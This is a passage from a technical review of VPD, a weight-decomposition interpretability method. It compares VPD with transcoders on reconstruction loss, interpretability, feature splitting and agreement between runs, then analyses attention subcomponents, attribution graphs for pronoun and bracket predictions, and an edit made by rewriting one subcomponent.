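| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
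|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active units per MLP reconstruction | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Active parameters per layer | 24,576 | 43,008 | 122,880 |

With the same count per module, VPD uses five times as many parameters as a per-layer transcoder. Comparing the two by count per module therefore favors VPD, while comparing them by active parameters puts it at a disadvantage.

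The counts exclude VPD's importance network, even though it is much larger than the language model. A transcoder has no separate network for this purpose, since its own encoder determines which latents are active. Excluding the importance network is fair if the network only identifies parts that are safe to remove. But long adversarial searches found damaging combinations of removals, so its predictions are not fully reliable.

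### Replacing all four MLPs

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose. The transcoders used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, here at 8, 16, 32 or 64. In VPD, the number of active subcomponents depends on how important a subcomponent must be to stay in. At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whichever of the three counts the researchers used.

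This test favours VPD, as the paper acknowledges. The transcoders were trained in the standard way, to reproduce the output of each MLP, while VPD is trained to reproduce the model's predictions. Cross-entropy depends only on the predictions. A transcoder may use some of its latents to represent parts of an MLP's output that hardly affect the next token, and those latents do little to improve its score here.

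### Training on the same objective

For a fairer comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, as VPD does. When all four MLPs are replaced, each transcoder can take as input either the residual stream as the original model computes it or the altered stream, which contains the errors of earlier transcoders. They trained some transcoders with each kind of input and others with only one MLP replaced at a time, then tested every version under all three conditions.

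| Method and training condition | Rise in loss, same condition | Rise in loss, different condition |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

(VPD's training does not correspond to any one condition, so its row gives the range over all three.)

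VPD no longer leads consistently. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained and tested on the original stream raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

Under a different condition, though, the transcoders did much worse. Loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5, which reduces the typical probability of the correct next token from about 1 in 15 to between 1 in 270 and 1 in 500. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern, while VPD's results hardly changed.

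Bushnaq and colleagues think that the later transcoders learn to compensate for errors in the earlier ones. For example, if the first transcoder writes 9 along some direction where the original MLP writes 10, the second can learn to add 1 whenever it reads 9, which corrects the total. If the second transcoder reads the original residual stream instead, it reads 10 and adds nothing, so the total stays at 9. The pair can therefore predict text well when the second transcoder reads the first's output, as it did in training, even though neither transcoder accurately reproduces its MLP.

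An exact copy of each MLP would do equally well under every condition, so the transcoders' failures are good evidence that they had learned something other than the MLPs' computation. VPD's stability is weaker evidence that it found the original computation, because its training masks random subsets of the matrices. The researchers point out that this covers situations much like all three tests. They trained each transcoder under only one condition, and training on a mixture of conditions might have made the transcoders more robust too.

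VPD's results were stable but fairly inaccurate. With only one MLP replaced, VPD raised the loss by at least 0.32, while transcoders trained for that condition raised it by at most 0.19. Oddly, VPD raised the loss about as much with one layer replaced as with four. In the whole-model test, keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0 in all 24 matrices raised the loss by just 0.23, so the two sets of measurements don't seem directly comparable.

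### The intruder test

A low loss does not mean that a person can understand the units, so Bushnaq and colleagues compared interpretability with an intruder test. A language model judge receives four passages in which a unit is active and one in which it is not, and has to find the one that doesn't belong. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The judge should do better when a unit responds to one recognisable kind of text. The researchers chose intruders with a similar density of activations so that the judge could not identify them by looking for the passage with more or fewer active tokens.

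A VPD unit counts as active when its causal importance is above a cutoff, and the result depends heavily on that cutoff. VPD scores much worse with a cutoff of 0 than with a cutoff of 0.1. At 0.1, it is competitive with transcoders trained in the standard way and scores better than transcoders trained on the model's predictions, the ones that matched or beat it on loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the cutoff is justified because leaving out the weaker subcomponents hardly changes the model's loss. This seems reasonable, but anyone using the decomposition should apply the same cutoff when reading it. The average of 205 needed subcomponents per token includes the weak ones, so the full list for a token will contain many that make little sense there.

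The scores depend on the importance network as well as the subcomponents, because the network determines which passages the judge sees. A subcomponent that reads a common direction could look specific if the network marks it as needed only in one kind of text. Whether that is misleading depends on how accurate the importances are.

The test also covers only the inputs on which a unit is active, not the unit's effect on the output. A good result on this small model may not hold on other models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports that VPD scored 0.20, exactly chance, on one MLP matrix of Gemma 2 2B.

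Feature splitting can even improve an intruder score. If a latent for base64 text splits into one for letters and one for digits, each new latent has a narrower set of examples, which may make an intruder easier to find. A method could therefore score well by producing thousands of very narrow units, so it matters whether VPD splits mechanisms this way.

### Live subcomponents at different capacities

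To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. They then counted the live ones, here meaning those active at least once per million tokens. Every run ended with between 6,500 and 7,000, with roughly the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. (The earlier count of 9,972 for the main run used a different definition.)

By contrast, nearly all latents stayed alive in transcoder dictionaries of both about 4,000 and about 32,000 latents, so the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The researchers say they have found the same lack of splitting in weight components in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a small language model trained on simple stories.

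In the web version of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe splitting as one example of a wider problem. A replacement layer with more capacity than the original can learn structure that the original could not represent. For example, a per-layer transcoder with 32,000 latents has about 50 million weights, while the MLP it replaces has 4.7 million.

Size alone cannot explain the difference, because VPD's subcomponents for a single MLP started with about 26 million numbers in the main run. Unlike transcoder latents, these subcomponents must add up to the original matrices and pass the removal test, which penalises splits that are too fine.

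Because the count stays flat, the researcher can choose a generous capacity without causing more splitting. This is an advantage over dictionaries, for which Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size is correct.

A flat count does not show that the model has about 6,500 to 7,000 mechanisms. The count could depend on the training penalties. For example, a frequency penalty that is too weak tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several roles. Some methods also give a flat count for reasons unrelated to mechanisms. SVD never returns more than 768 nonzero pieces for any matrix in this model, however many you ask for, and each piece can mix several mechanisms.

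### Agreement between runs

If VPD finds the one correct set of parts, runs with different random seeds should return the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD and several types of transcoder with five seeds each. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each unit in one run and the most similar unit in another.

| Units compared | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
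| Per-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |

VPD's consistency is well above its starting point and slightly higher than that of transcoders trained on predictions, but much lower than that of per-layer transcoders with standard training. The training objective seems to matter more here than the choice between weights and activations. Training per-layer transcoders on predictions instead of MLP outputs nearly halves their consistency, perhaps because many different internal computations lead to similar predictions.

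For whole subcomponents, the average similarity is 0.28. A lower figure is expected here, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read directions and their write directions. If both pairs of directions have a similarity of 0.53, for example, the subcomponents score 0.28. The average was 0.01 before training, so the runs have something in common, but a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run.

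Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for splitting by checking whether units from a small decomposition each had more than one match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions as a match. In the transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57.0 per cent had several matches in the one with 32,000. Only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the half-size VPD run had several matches in the run with four times the original capacity. But VPD runs of different sizes had low similarity overall, which weakens this test. A subcomponent with no match counts as unsplit, so the test would find no splitting between two completely unrelated decompositions. The flat count of live subcomponents is better evidence against splitting.

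Low agreement between seeds is one of the main complaints about sparse autoencoders, and here it applies to VPD too. A possible defence is that subcomponents from different runs might cover much the same space but divide it differently, like the unstable latents Gerasimov and colleagues studied. Two runs could do this with the 2×2 identity matrix.

If that were the main reason for the disagreement, grouping the subcomponents into larger components should make the runs agree much better, but it raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. This does not rule the explanation out, because the grouping algorithm was not carefully tuned and may divide the same subcomponents differently in each run.

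Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and they care more about faithfulness than reproducibility. Faithfulness may be enough for editing a model, since any decomposition that correctly predicts the effect of an edit will do. But it is hard to call a particular subcomponent one of the network's mechanisms if it would probably not appear after retraining with another seed.

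## Attention computed across several heads

The transcoders in this comparison replaced only MLPs. VPD also decomposed the model's 16 attention matrices, using the same losses and masks. Attention has been hard to fit into activation dictionaries, so this could be one of the main advantages of decomposing weights.

### What makes attention hard for dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary explains one activation at one position, but an attention weight depends on two positions. An autoencoder trained on attention outputs can show what information arrived, but not why the head attended to the position it came from. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives similar reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. Heads have high rank, act over the whole context and combine two circuits, the QK circuit (the query and key matrices) and the OV circuit (the value and output matrices).

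Heads may also be the wrong units of analysis. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that one head can take part in several units of attention and one unit can span several heads, which they call attention superposition. As evidence, they cite heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms, an inspection of GPT-2 that left more than 90 per cent of its heads uninterpreted, and a toy model by Jermyn and colleagues that packs five known attention units into two heads.

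Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to use "superposition" only for a layer that performs more computations than it has heads. A behaviour can span several heads even if the layer has more heads than computations.

### Splitting a score into pairs

The query matrix has a block of 128 rows for each of the model's six heads. A rank-one subcomponent of this matrix has a single read direction $v$, but its write vector $u$ consists of six segments, one per head. It therefore reads one property of a token and can write a different query in each head. The key matrix has the same structure, so for head $h$

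$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u^h_{Q,c}\, v_{Q,c}^\top, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_{c'} u^h_{K,c'}\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

Bushnaq and colleagues substitute these sums into the attention score. Ignoring token positions for the moment, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

$$s^h_{ij} = (W_Q^h x_i) \cdot (W_K^h x_j) = \sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\,(u^h_{Q,c} \cdot u^h_{K,c'})\,(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

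Each term pairs one query subcomponent with one key subcomponent. It is the product of three values: what the query subcomponent reads at the current token, how well the two subcomponents' write vectors match in this head, and what the key subcomponent reads at the earlier token.

For example, suppose a query subcomponent reads a value of 2 and a key subcomponent reads a value of 3. If both write the vector (1, 0) in head A, the pair adds 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 to that head's score. If a second key subcomponent reads 1 and writes (−2, 0) in head A, it and the same query subcomponent add 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4, so the two pairs add 2 in total. If the query subcomponent writes (0, 1) in head B and the first key subcomponent writes (1, 0), the vectors are perpendicular and the pair adds nothing to that head's score, even though both subcomponents' weights are as large there as in head A.

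Most of the case studies concern layer 1, the second of the four layers, which has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. That makes 720 pairs in each head. (The sum is exact only if it also includes the dead subcomponents and the small remainders.)

The model also uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Only the distance between the two positions, $\tau = i - j$, affects their dot product. A rotation matrix $R_\tau$ therefore goes between the two write vectors, and each term becomes

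$$(v_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^{h\top}_{Q,c} R_\tau\, u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

With this matrix, a pair can have a larger dot product at some distances than at others. If two write vectors of length 1 lie in a plane that rotates by 30 degrees per position, and they line up exactly at a distance of one token, their dot product is 1 at that distance and 0.87, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 at distances of two, three, four and five tokens. In a single plane it would return to 1 at a distance of 13 tokens, but a head has many planes that rotate at different speeds, and it can combine them to attend more strongly to recent tokens over a longer range.

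### Static and data-dependent interaction strength

Bushnaq and colleagues define two measures based on these terms. The static interaction strength estimates how a pair affects the score when both subcomponents are in use:

$$S(c, c', \tau, h) = \epsilon_c\, \epsilon_{c'}\, \|v_{Q,c}\|\, \|v_{K,c'}\|\; u^{h\top}_{Q,c} R_\tau\, u^h_{K,c'}$$

The measure must include the lengths of the read vectors because doubling $v$ and halving $u$ leaves a subcomponent unchanged. The factors $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_{c'}$ are 1 or −1, depending on whether the subcomponent's reading is usually positive or negative on tokens where it is causally important. Without them, the measure could have the wrong sign. The researchers admit that the measure is not completely static, because the signs come from data.

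To compare heads, they subtract each head's mean strength and divide by its standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale do not matter because each head has its own softmax. This is not quite right, because the scale of a head's scores determines how sharply it attends. If two positions have scores of 0 and 0.1, they get about 48 and 52 per cent of the attention, but if the scores are 0 and 10, the second position gets nearly all of it. The standardised strengths show which pairs and distances stand out within a head, but a pair that stands out might have little effect on what the head attends to.

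The data-dependent interaction strength is the term a pair actually contributes to the attention score between two positions in a text. These terms add up to the score, so you can leave out one pair, apply the softmax again and see how the attention changes. Because the terms add up only before the softmax, a pair that contributes half the score does not necessarily account for half the attention.

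### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token before the current one. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1 (numbering starts at 0), which puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token, but less strongly.

The layer's largest query subcomponent, q:316, is causally important on 96.7 per cent of tokens, and its largest key subcomponent, k:329, on 99.8 per cent. Both have their greatest weight in head 1 and substantial weight in other heads. In several heads, their static interaction is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative further back. Because both subcomponents are almost always in use, their interaction depends much less on what a token means than on how far back it is.

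Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first ablated query subcomponents and measured average attention over a set of prompts. Ablating q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly, while ablating any of the others did not noticeably change the average. Ablating q:316 removes its interactions with every key, so this test can't isolate the effect of one pair. They therefore also subtracted only the interaction between q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had given them moderate or strong attention.

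These results are good evidence that one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Why this involves several heads is less clear. The heads might all carry the same information to protect against noise, or each might carry a different part of it.

### What the heads carry

The OV circuit of head $h$ is the product $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$. Its rank is at most 128, so a head can move at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. In principle, six heads could read six non-overlapping subspaces and together copy the previous token's whole state.

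To measure the overlap, Bushnaq and colleagues construct a matrix for what each head reads and another for what it writes:

$$M_{\text{read}} = W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}, \qquad M_{\text{write}} = W_{OV} W_{OV}^\top$$

They compare two heads with the cosine similarity of their matrices, calculated as if each matrix were one long vector. The similarity is 1 if two heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if they read completely separate ones. Two random heads of this size have an expected similarity of

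$$\frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.143$$

The researchers also weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it, because overlap in directions the model rarely uses does not matter. They use simulation to calculate a separate random baseline for this version.

With this weighting, the heads' read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. This suggests that the heads follow the same rule about where to attend but mostly move different information from there. That would let the model copy more of the previous token's state than one head could. The differences from random are small, and the researchers treat this conclusion as tentative. Comparing subspaces also doesn't show whether later layers use what the heads move.

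### Syntax boundaries and "it is"

The same query subcomponent, q:316, takes part in a second behaviour with k:119, which is important on about 16 per cent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, newlines and common linking words such as "and". This interaction tends to be strongest further back, so the pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

The range differs between heads. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend a few tokens back, and head 2 attends only weakly to very recent ones. One pair can have all these ranges because its write vectors have a separate segment for each head. The value subcomponents most often used with k:119 also respond mainly to punctuation and formatting. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a bulleted list, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers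 use it.

The third behaviour depends more on particular words. Query subcomponent q:308 reads strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "becomes", but it is usually causally important only if "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It matters in "there is" and usually not in "she is". This is because a query needs a matching key, and q:308 has two main ones:

- k:218 reads the word "it", whether the word refers to something ("it is mine") or not ("it is likely that").
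- k:485 reads "there" most strongly, but also "here" and "it".

The pairs overlap but are not identical. For example, in the phrase "make it probable", q:308 attends to "it" through k:218 but not through k:485. The detector also makes mistakes, as a verb late in a passage may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The detector mostly uses head 3 and, to a lesser extent, head 5, so VPD can find behaviours fairly concentrated in one head.

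In both cases, the evidence comes from interaction strengths and example texts. The previous-token case has stronger support because the researchers ablated the query subcomponent and measured how average attention changed.

### Weight in several heads as evidence

None of the layer's query or key subcomponents has all its weight in a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the computation spans several heads. Even a random write vector would put about a sixth of its squared length in each head, and none of VPD's losses rewards confining a subcomponent to one head. As the example with heads A and B showed, two subcomponents can both have weight in a head without interacting there. A pair also has no effect if it adds the same amount to the score of every earlier position, because the softmax cancels it.

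VPD's importance penalty can favor combining heads. If two heads each attend to the previous token, and their query matrices read the same direction on the same tokens, one subcomponent can serve both, while two separate subcomponents would incur twice the penalty. VPD could therefore produce a single subcomponent even if the heads work independently and later layers use their outputs for unrelated purposes.

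Ablating q:316 shows that its weight in the other heads has an effect, and that several heads use the same rule to choose where to attend. To test whether they also compute something together, one could remove q:316 from one head at a time, then from several at once, and compare how the model's predictions change. If the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, that would suggest later layers combine the heads' outputs. The conclusion would also need to hold in other decompositions, because a typical VPD subcomponent has no close match in a run with a different random seed.

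### Explaining attention with features

Dictionaries can also split an attention score into pairs. Suppose a sparse autoencoder's active latents have strengths $f_a$ and directions $d_a$ at position $i$, and $f_b$ and $d_b$ at position $j$. Then, again ignoring the rotation for distance,

$$s^h_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a f_b\, (W_Q^h d_a) \cdot (W_K^h d_b)$$

This formula keeps the matrices whole and splits the activations, while VPD does the opposite. With 50 active latents at each position, the formula has 2,500 pairs of latents, and the autoencoder's reconstruction errors add more terms.

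In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explain attention patterns through interactions between features. They add the results to attribution graphs, which trace how active units influence one another on a prompt. This largely answers the complaint that dictionaries can't explain why a head attends where it does. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the method does not identify functional units that span several heads.

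*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses a similar split after further training has made a model's attention sparser. In one example, a small set of heads moves information from position 5 to position 8 so the model can produce an opposite. The paper identifies which features at each position raise the attention score. Sparser attention leaves fewer connections to explain, but the explanation applies to the retrained model.

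Other methods look for pairs of directions within a head. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) takes the singular vectors of each head's combined query-key matrix, $W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h$. The rationale is that if a head has to give a high score to one pair of vectors, the rank-one matrix of a given norm that maximizes the score has singular vectors along those two directions. A few singular vectors may then account for most of a score. The paper notes that this doesn't describe every head, since some check whether two tokens are identical, for example.

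*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) provides a useful control in a toy model, where a few singular vectors accounted for the attention only when the relevant features were present. In heads from Pythia's circuit for identifying indirect objects, the decomposition generally became sparser during training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead uses data to find low-rank parts of the query-key space, including some for categories of meaning. A method that treats each head separately would need a further step to find behaviours that span several heads.

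### Replacing attention with thousands of small heads

The multitoken transcoder, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, lets a single feature use several heads. Each feature has a vector of weights that combines the attention patterns of the original heads into a single pattern for that feature. However, the method does not explain the original patterns.

He and colleagues replace the whole attention layer. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), uses thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction $w_v$ from earlier tokens and writes one direction $w_o$:

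$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute at each position. Like a transcoder, Lorsa learns to predict the original layer's output.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
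| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query-key circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

About 25 per cent of the units that Lorsa learned span several of the original heads. This share is much smaller than the weight norms in VPD might suggest, though the models and criteria differ. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by finding an earlier place where "you" followed the current word. Two original heads contribute almost equally to it.

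Lorsa also produced narrower versions of known heads, such as induction heads for surnames or abbreviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads retrieve the first number in the prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads retrieve 62 in the same way. This is a convincing example of a computation that is easy to understand only by looking at several units together.

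On an automated interpretability test in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher than sparse autoencoders of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. So the added attention mechanism doesn't seem to make the units harder to interpret. In the version published at ICLR 2026, He and colleagues also report induction heads that work on characters within tokens. They describe an early attempt to replace every part of a toy transformer with sparse units, which revealed clear circuits.

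Lorsa's main limitation is in the query and key matrices. Reducing their dimensions to match the single value direction made the replacement much less accurate, so Lorsa keeps them at full width and shares them across groups of 64 or 128 heads. Each head has a simple output, but where it attends can still depend on a mix of many features. He et al. suggest that some attention units may need several query-key dimensions. An induction head, for instance, has to match many different previous tokens. VPD can represent such a unit as several query-key pairs, but someone then has to recognise that the pairs belong together.

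Lorsa also shares some problems with other dictionaries. Most of its heads were inactive, as were most latents in attention autoencoders. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that attention outputs have a low-rank structure, which might partly explain the inactivity. Lorsa's errors also resemble those of autoencoders trained on the same layer, so the two methods may miss some of the same structure.

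## Tracing predictions and editing behaviour through weight components

The attention case studies covered one layer at a time, but a prediction depends on all the layers in series. Bushnaq and colleagues traced predictions from the input words to the output by connecting VPD's subcomponents in attribution graphs. Each edge in a graph measures how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt. They also changed the model's behaviour by rewriting a single subcomponent.

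### Building the graph

Each node is a subcomponent at one token position. Its activation is the amount of its read direction in the vector $x$ that enters its matrix, $a_c = v_c \cdot x$. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $c$ has the strength

$$\text{attr}(s \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} a_s\, g_s$$

where $g_s$ is the source's causal importance. The star means that the gradient may not pass through any other subcomponent on its way from source to target, so the edge measures only direct influence.

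Suppose a source has an activation of 4 and an importance of 1. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the target directly and 2 to an intermediate subcomponent, which passes on 0.3 per unit to the target. The ordinary derivative is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. Stopping the gradient at the intermediate subcomponent reduces this to 0.5, so the edge has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The indirect influence appears in the intermediate subcomponent's own edges. Direct edges can also skip layers, because every later block reads the residual stream.

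Most prompts need hundreds of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues prune the graph by learning new importances for a single prediction while keeping the subcomponents fixed. VPD's training compares the masked model with the original on every possible next token at every position, whereas pruning optimises only for a high probability of one token at one position, with as few important subcomponents as possible. The pruning loss gives equal weight to random masks and worst-case masks. For comparison, the researchers also pruned graphs using the importances as masks, which deletes any subcomponent with an importance of 0.

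### The princess and her crown

On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Pruning with the importances as masks leaves six subcomponents, in two pathways:

- Four carry gender. Two in the MLP of layer 0 respond to "princess", a value subcomponent in layer 3 reads the result at that position, and an output subcomponent writes it into the residual stream at "lost".
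- Two in the MLP of layer 2 respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun.

The verb pathway is sensitive to context. In "I'd like to do something like this", one of its subcomponents is important on "do" and the first "like" but not on the second. The gender pathway is less specific, since one of its MLP subcomponents is active on female names and text about women but also in unrelated contexts, particularly scientific ones. Still, when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the gender pathway's output subcomponent from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his".

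Pruning with random and worst-case masks leaves 150 subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her" with each graph.

| Masks used in the test | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst-case masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" on their own, and they also predict "her" on "The lady lost her crown". But they cannot suppress the pathways that would predict other words, so the prediction fails when the worst-case masks restore some of the missing parts.

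The six also include no query or key subcomponents, so every attention score is zero and each head divides its attention equally among all positions up to "lost". In the original model, query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token direct attention to the previous position, which here is "princess". The small circuit therefore reaches the right answer with a different attention pattern.

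The smaller graph's high score is another warning sign. The original model gives 41 per cent of the probability to words other than "her", and a full explanation would include the parts that support those words. The pruning objective rewards leaving those parts out. The larger graph has the same problem. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000 by itself, so it doesn't explain why the original model was only moderately confident.

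It is unclear how many of the 150 subcomponents the model uses for this prediction. Because the worst-case search runs on only one prompt, it can exploit noise from unused circuits, and some subcomponents may be in the graph only to counteract that noise. The probability still falls from 0.586 to 0.443 under worst-case masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the graph misses some of the relevant computation.

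### What this means for other small circuits

Pruning with random masks alone also produced a misleading circuit, even though fixing the subcomponents during pruning might have been expected to leave little room for one. The resulting graph had 14 subcomponents, and worst-case masks again reduced the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. This adds to Bushnaq and colleagues' doubts about published circuits, since many methods mask without a worst-case search.

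A small circuit found this way can still identify parts that matter, as the change from "her" to "his" shows, but that doesn't mean the other parts are irrelevant. Over a hundred other parts may affect the same prediction, so editing the six subcomponents to change the model's pronouns could easily produce surprising results.

### The prince

In "The prince lost his crown", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The graph pruned with worst-case masks has 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95, including those that detect the verb, also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. The prince graph lacks the subcomponents that carry femaleness. Worst-case masks lower the probability of "his" to 0.383, so this graph is incomplete too.

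Pruning with importances as masks again leaves six subcomponents. Four of them connect "prince" to the position of "lost", but they are less specific to gender than their counterparts in the princess circuit. They are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless it detects a woman. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". Removing only the femaleness output from the full model also made "his" the top prediction, which is better evidence because the rest of the model was intact.

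### Closing an angle bracket

On the prompt "< u , v >", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v", so it must have information from the opening bracket three tokens earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues removed several of the pruned graph's 158 subcomponents from the full model to see how much each contributed.

| Removed from the full model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
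| One of two MLP subcomponents with the strongest edges to ">" | 0.158 or 0.243 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
| Attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.02 |
| Attention outputs in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

The two MLP subcomponents, in layers 2 and 3, seem to act mostly independently. Removing them one at a time divides the odds of ">" by about 6.4 and 3.8. If they were fully independent, removing both would divide the odds by about 24, and the actual figure is 25. Without them, the model favours other delimiters such as ")", so it still predicts a closing bracket, but not the right kind.

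In layer 1, query subcomponent q:316 at "v" pairs with k:329 and k:119 at the opening bracket, the same pairs that direct attention to recent tokens and to syntax boundaries. The layer 2 query depends partly on layer 1's output and matches keys at opening delimiters. Layer 2 also helps distinguish the kinds of bracket. Removing its attention outputs raises the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075.

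Removing all of layer 3's attention except one output subcomponent has much less effect. Removing that subcomponent too practically destroys the prediction, probably because it sets the typical size of the activations that later parts of the model receive.

Removing layer 1's attention outputs also checks the masks. It lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015 in the full model and to 0.021 in the pruned graph under worst-case masks. With the importances as masks, the same removal leaves the probability at about 1.000, which would suggest that layer 1's attention is irrelevant. This is stronger evidence against importance masks than the princess result, because removing parts from the full model involves no search for damaging combinations, so the drop in probability cannot come from exploiting noise.

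### Influences without functions

An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced later ones on one prompt. It doesn't contain the functions that connect the nodes, so you would still need the model to compute the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say that they have not yet explained the network's computation.

Two networks can have identical edges and different functions. Suppose that sources $a$ and $b$ both have an activation of 3 and an importance of 1, and that the target receives one of these:

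$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 4) \qquad\qquad \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(b)$$

The derivative with respect to each source is 1 in both cases, so every edge has a strength of 3. The function on the left detects a combination, so it outputs 2 when both sources are present and 0 if you remove either one. The function on the right adds two independent contributions, so removing one source lowers its output from 6 to 3. Someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which function it computes, and they can't determine that from the edge strengths.

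This problem arises inside every MLP. If a subcomponent of the input matrix writes $u$ to the neurons and a subcomponent of the output matrix reads $v$ from them, the derivative between the two is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{3072} v_n\, g'(h_n)\, u_n$$

where $h_n$ is the total input to neuron $n$ and $g'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity there. Other subcomponents also contribute to $h_n$, so the edge changes when they do. Edges through the residual stream are simpler because, as with transcoder latents, they depend on a dot product of fixed vectors, apart from normalisation. Gradients also understate influence through saturated attention, as they did in APD.

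In a preliminary analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents tend to interact at MLP neurons in simpler ways than the worst case, but they call this evidence far from definitive. They suspect that VPD's training indirectly encourages these simpler interactions, because it would be hard to make many subcomponents removable in any combination if they interacted heavily. What happens at these nonlinearities is still mostly unexplained.

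### Rewriting one subcomponent

A rank-one subcomponent offers a simple kind of edit: keep the direction it reads and change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". A rule that always predicts "o" after a colon would not work, because colons have many other uses. Six subcomponents in layer 2's MLP output matrix are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all on the same character elsewhere, and the researchers chose one of them. With $u$ and $v$ for its write and read vectors, the edited matrix is

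$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right) v^\top$$

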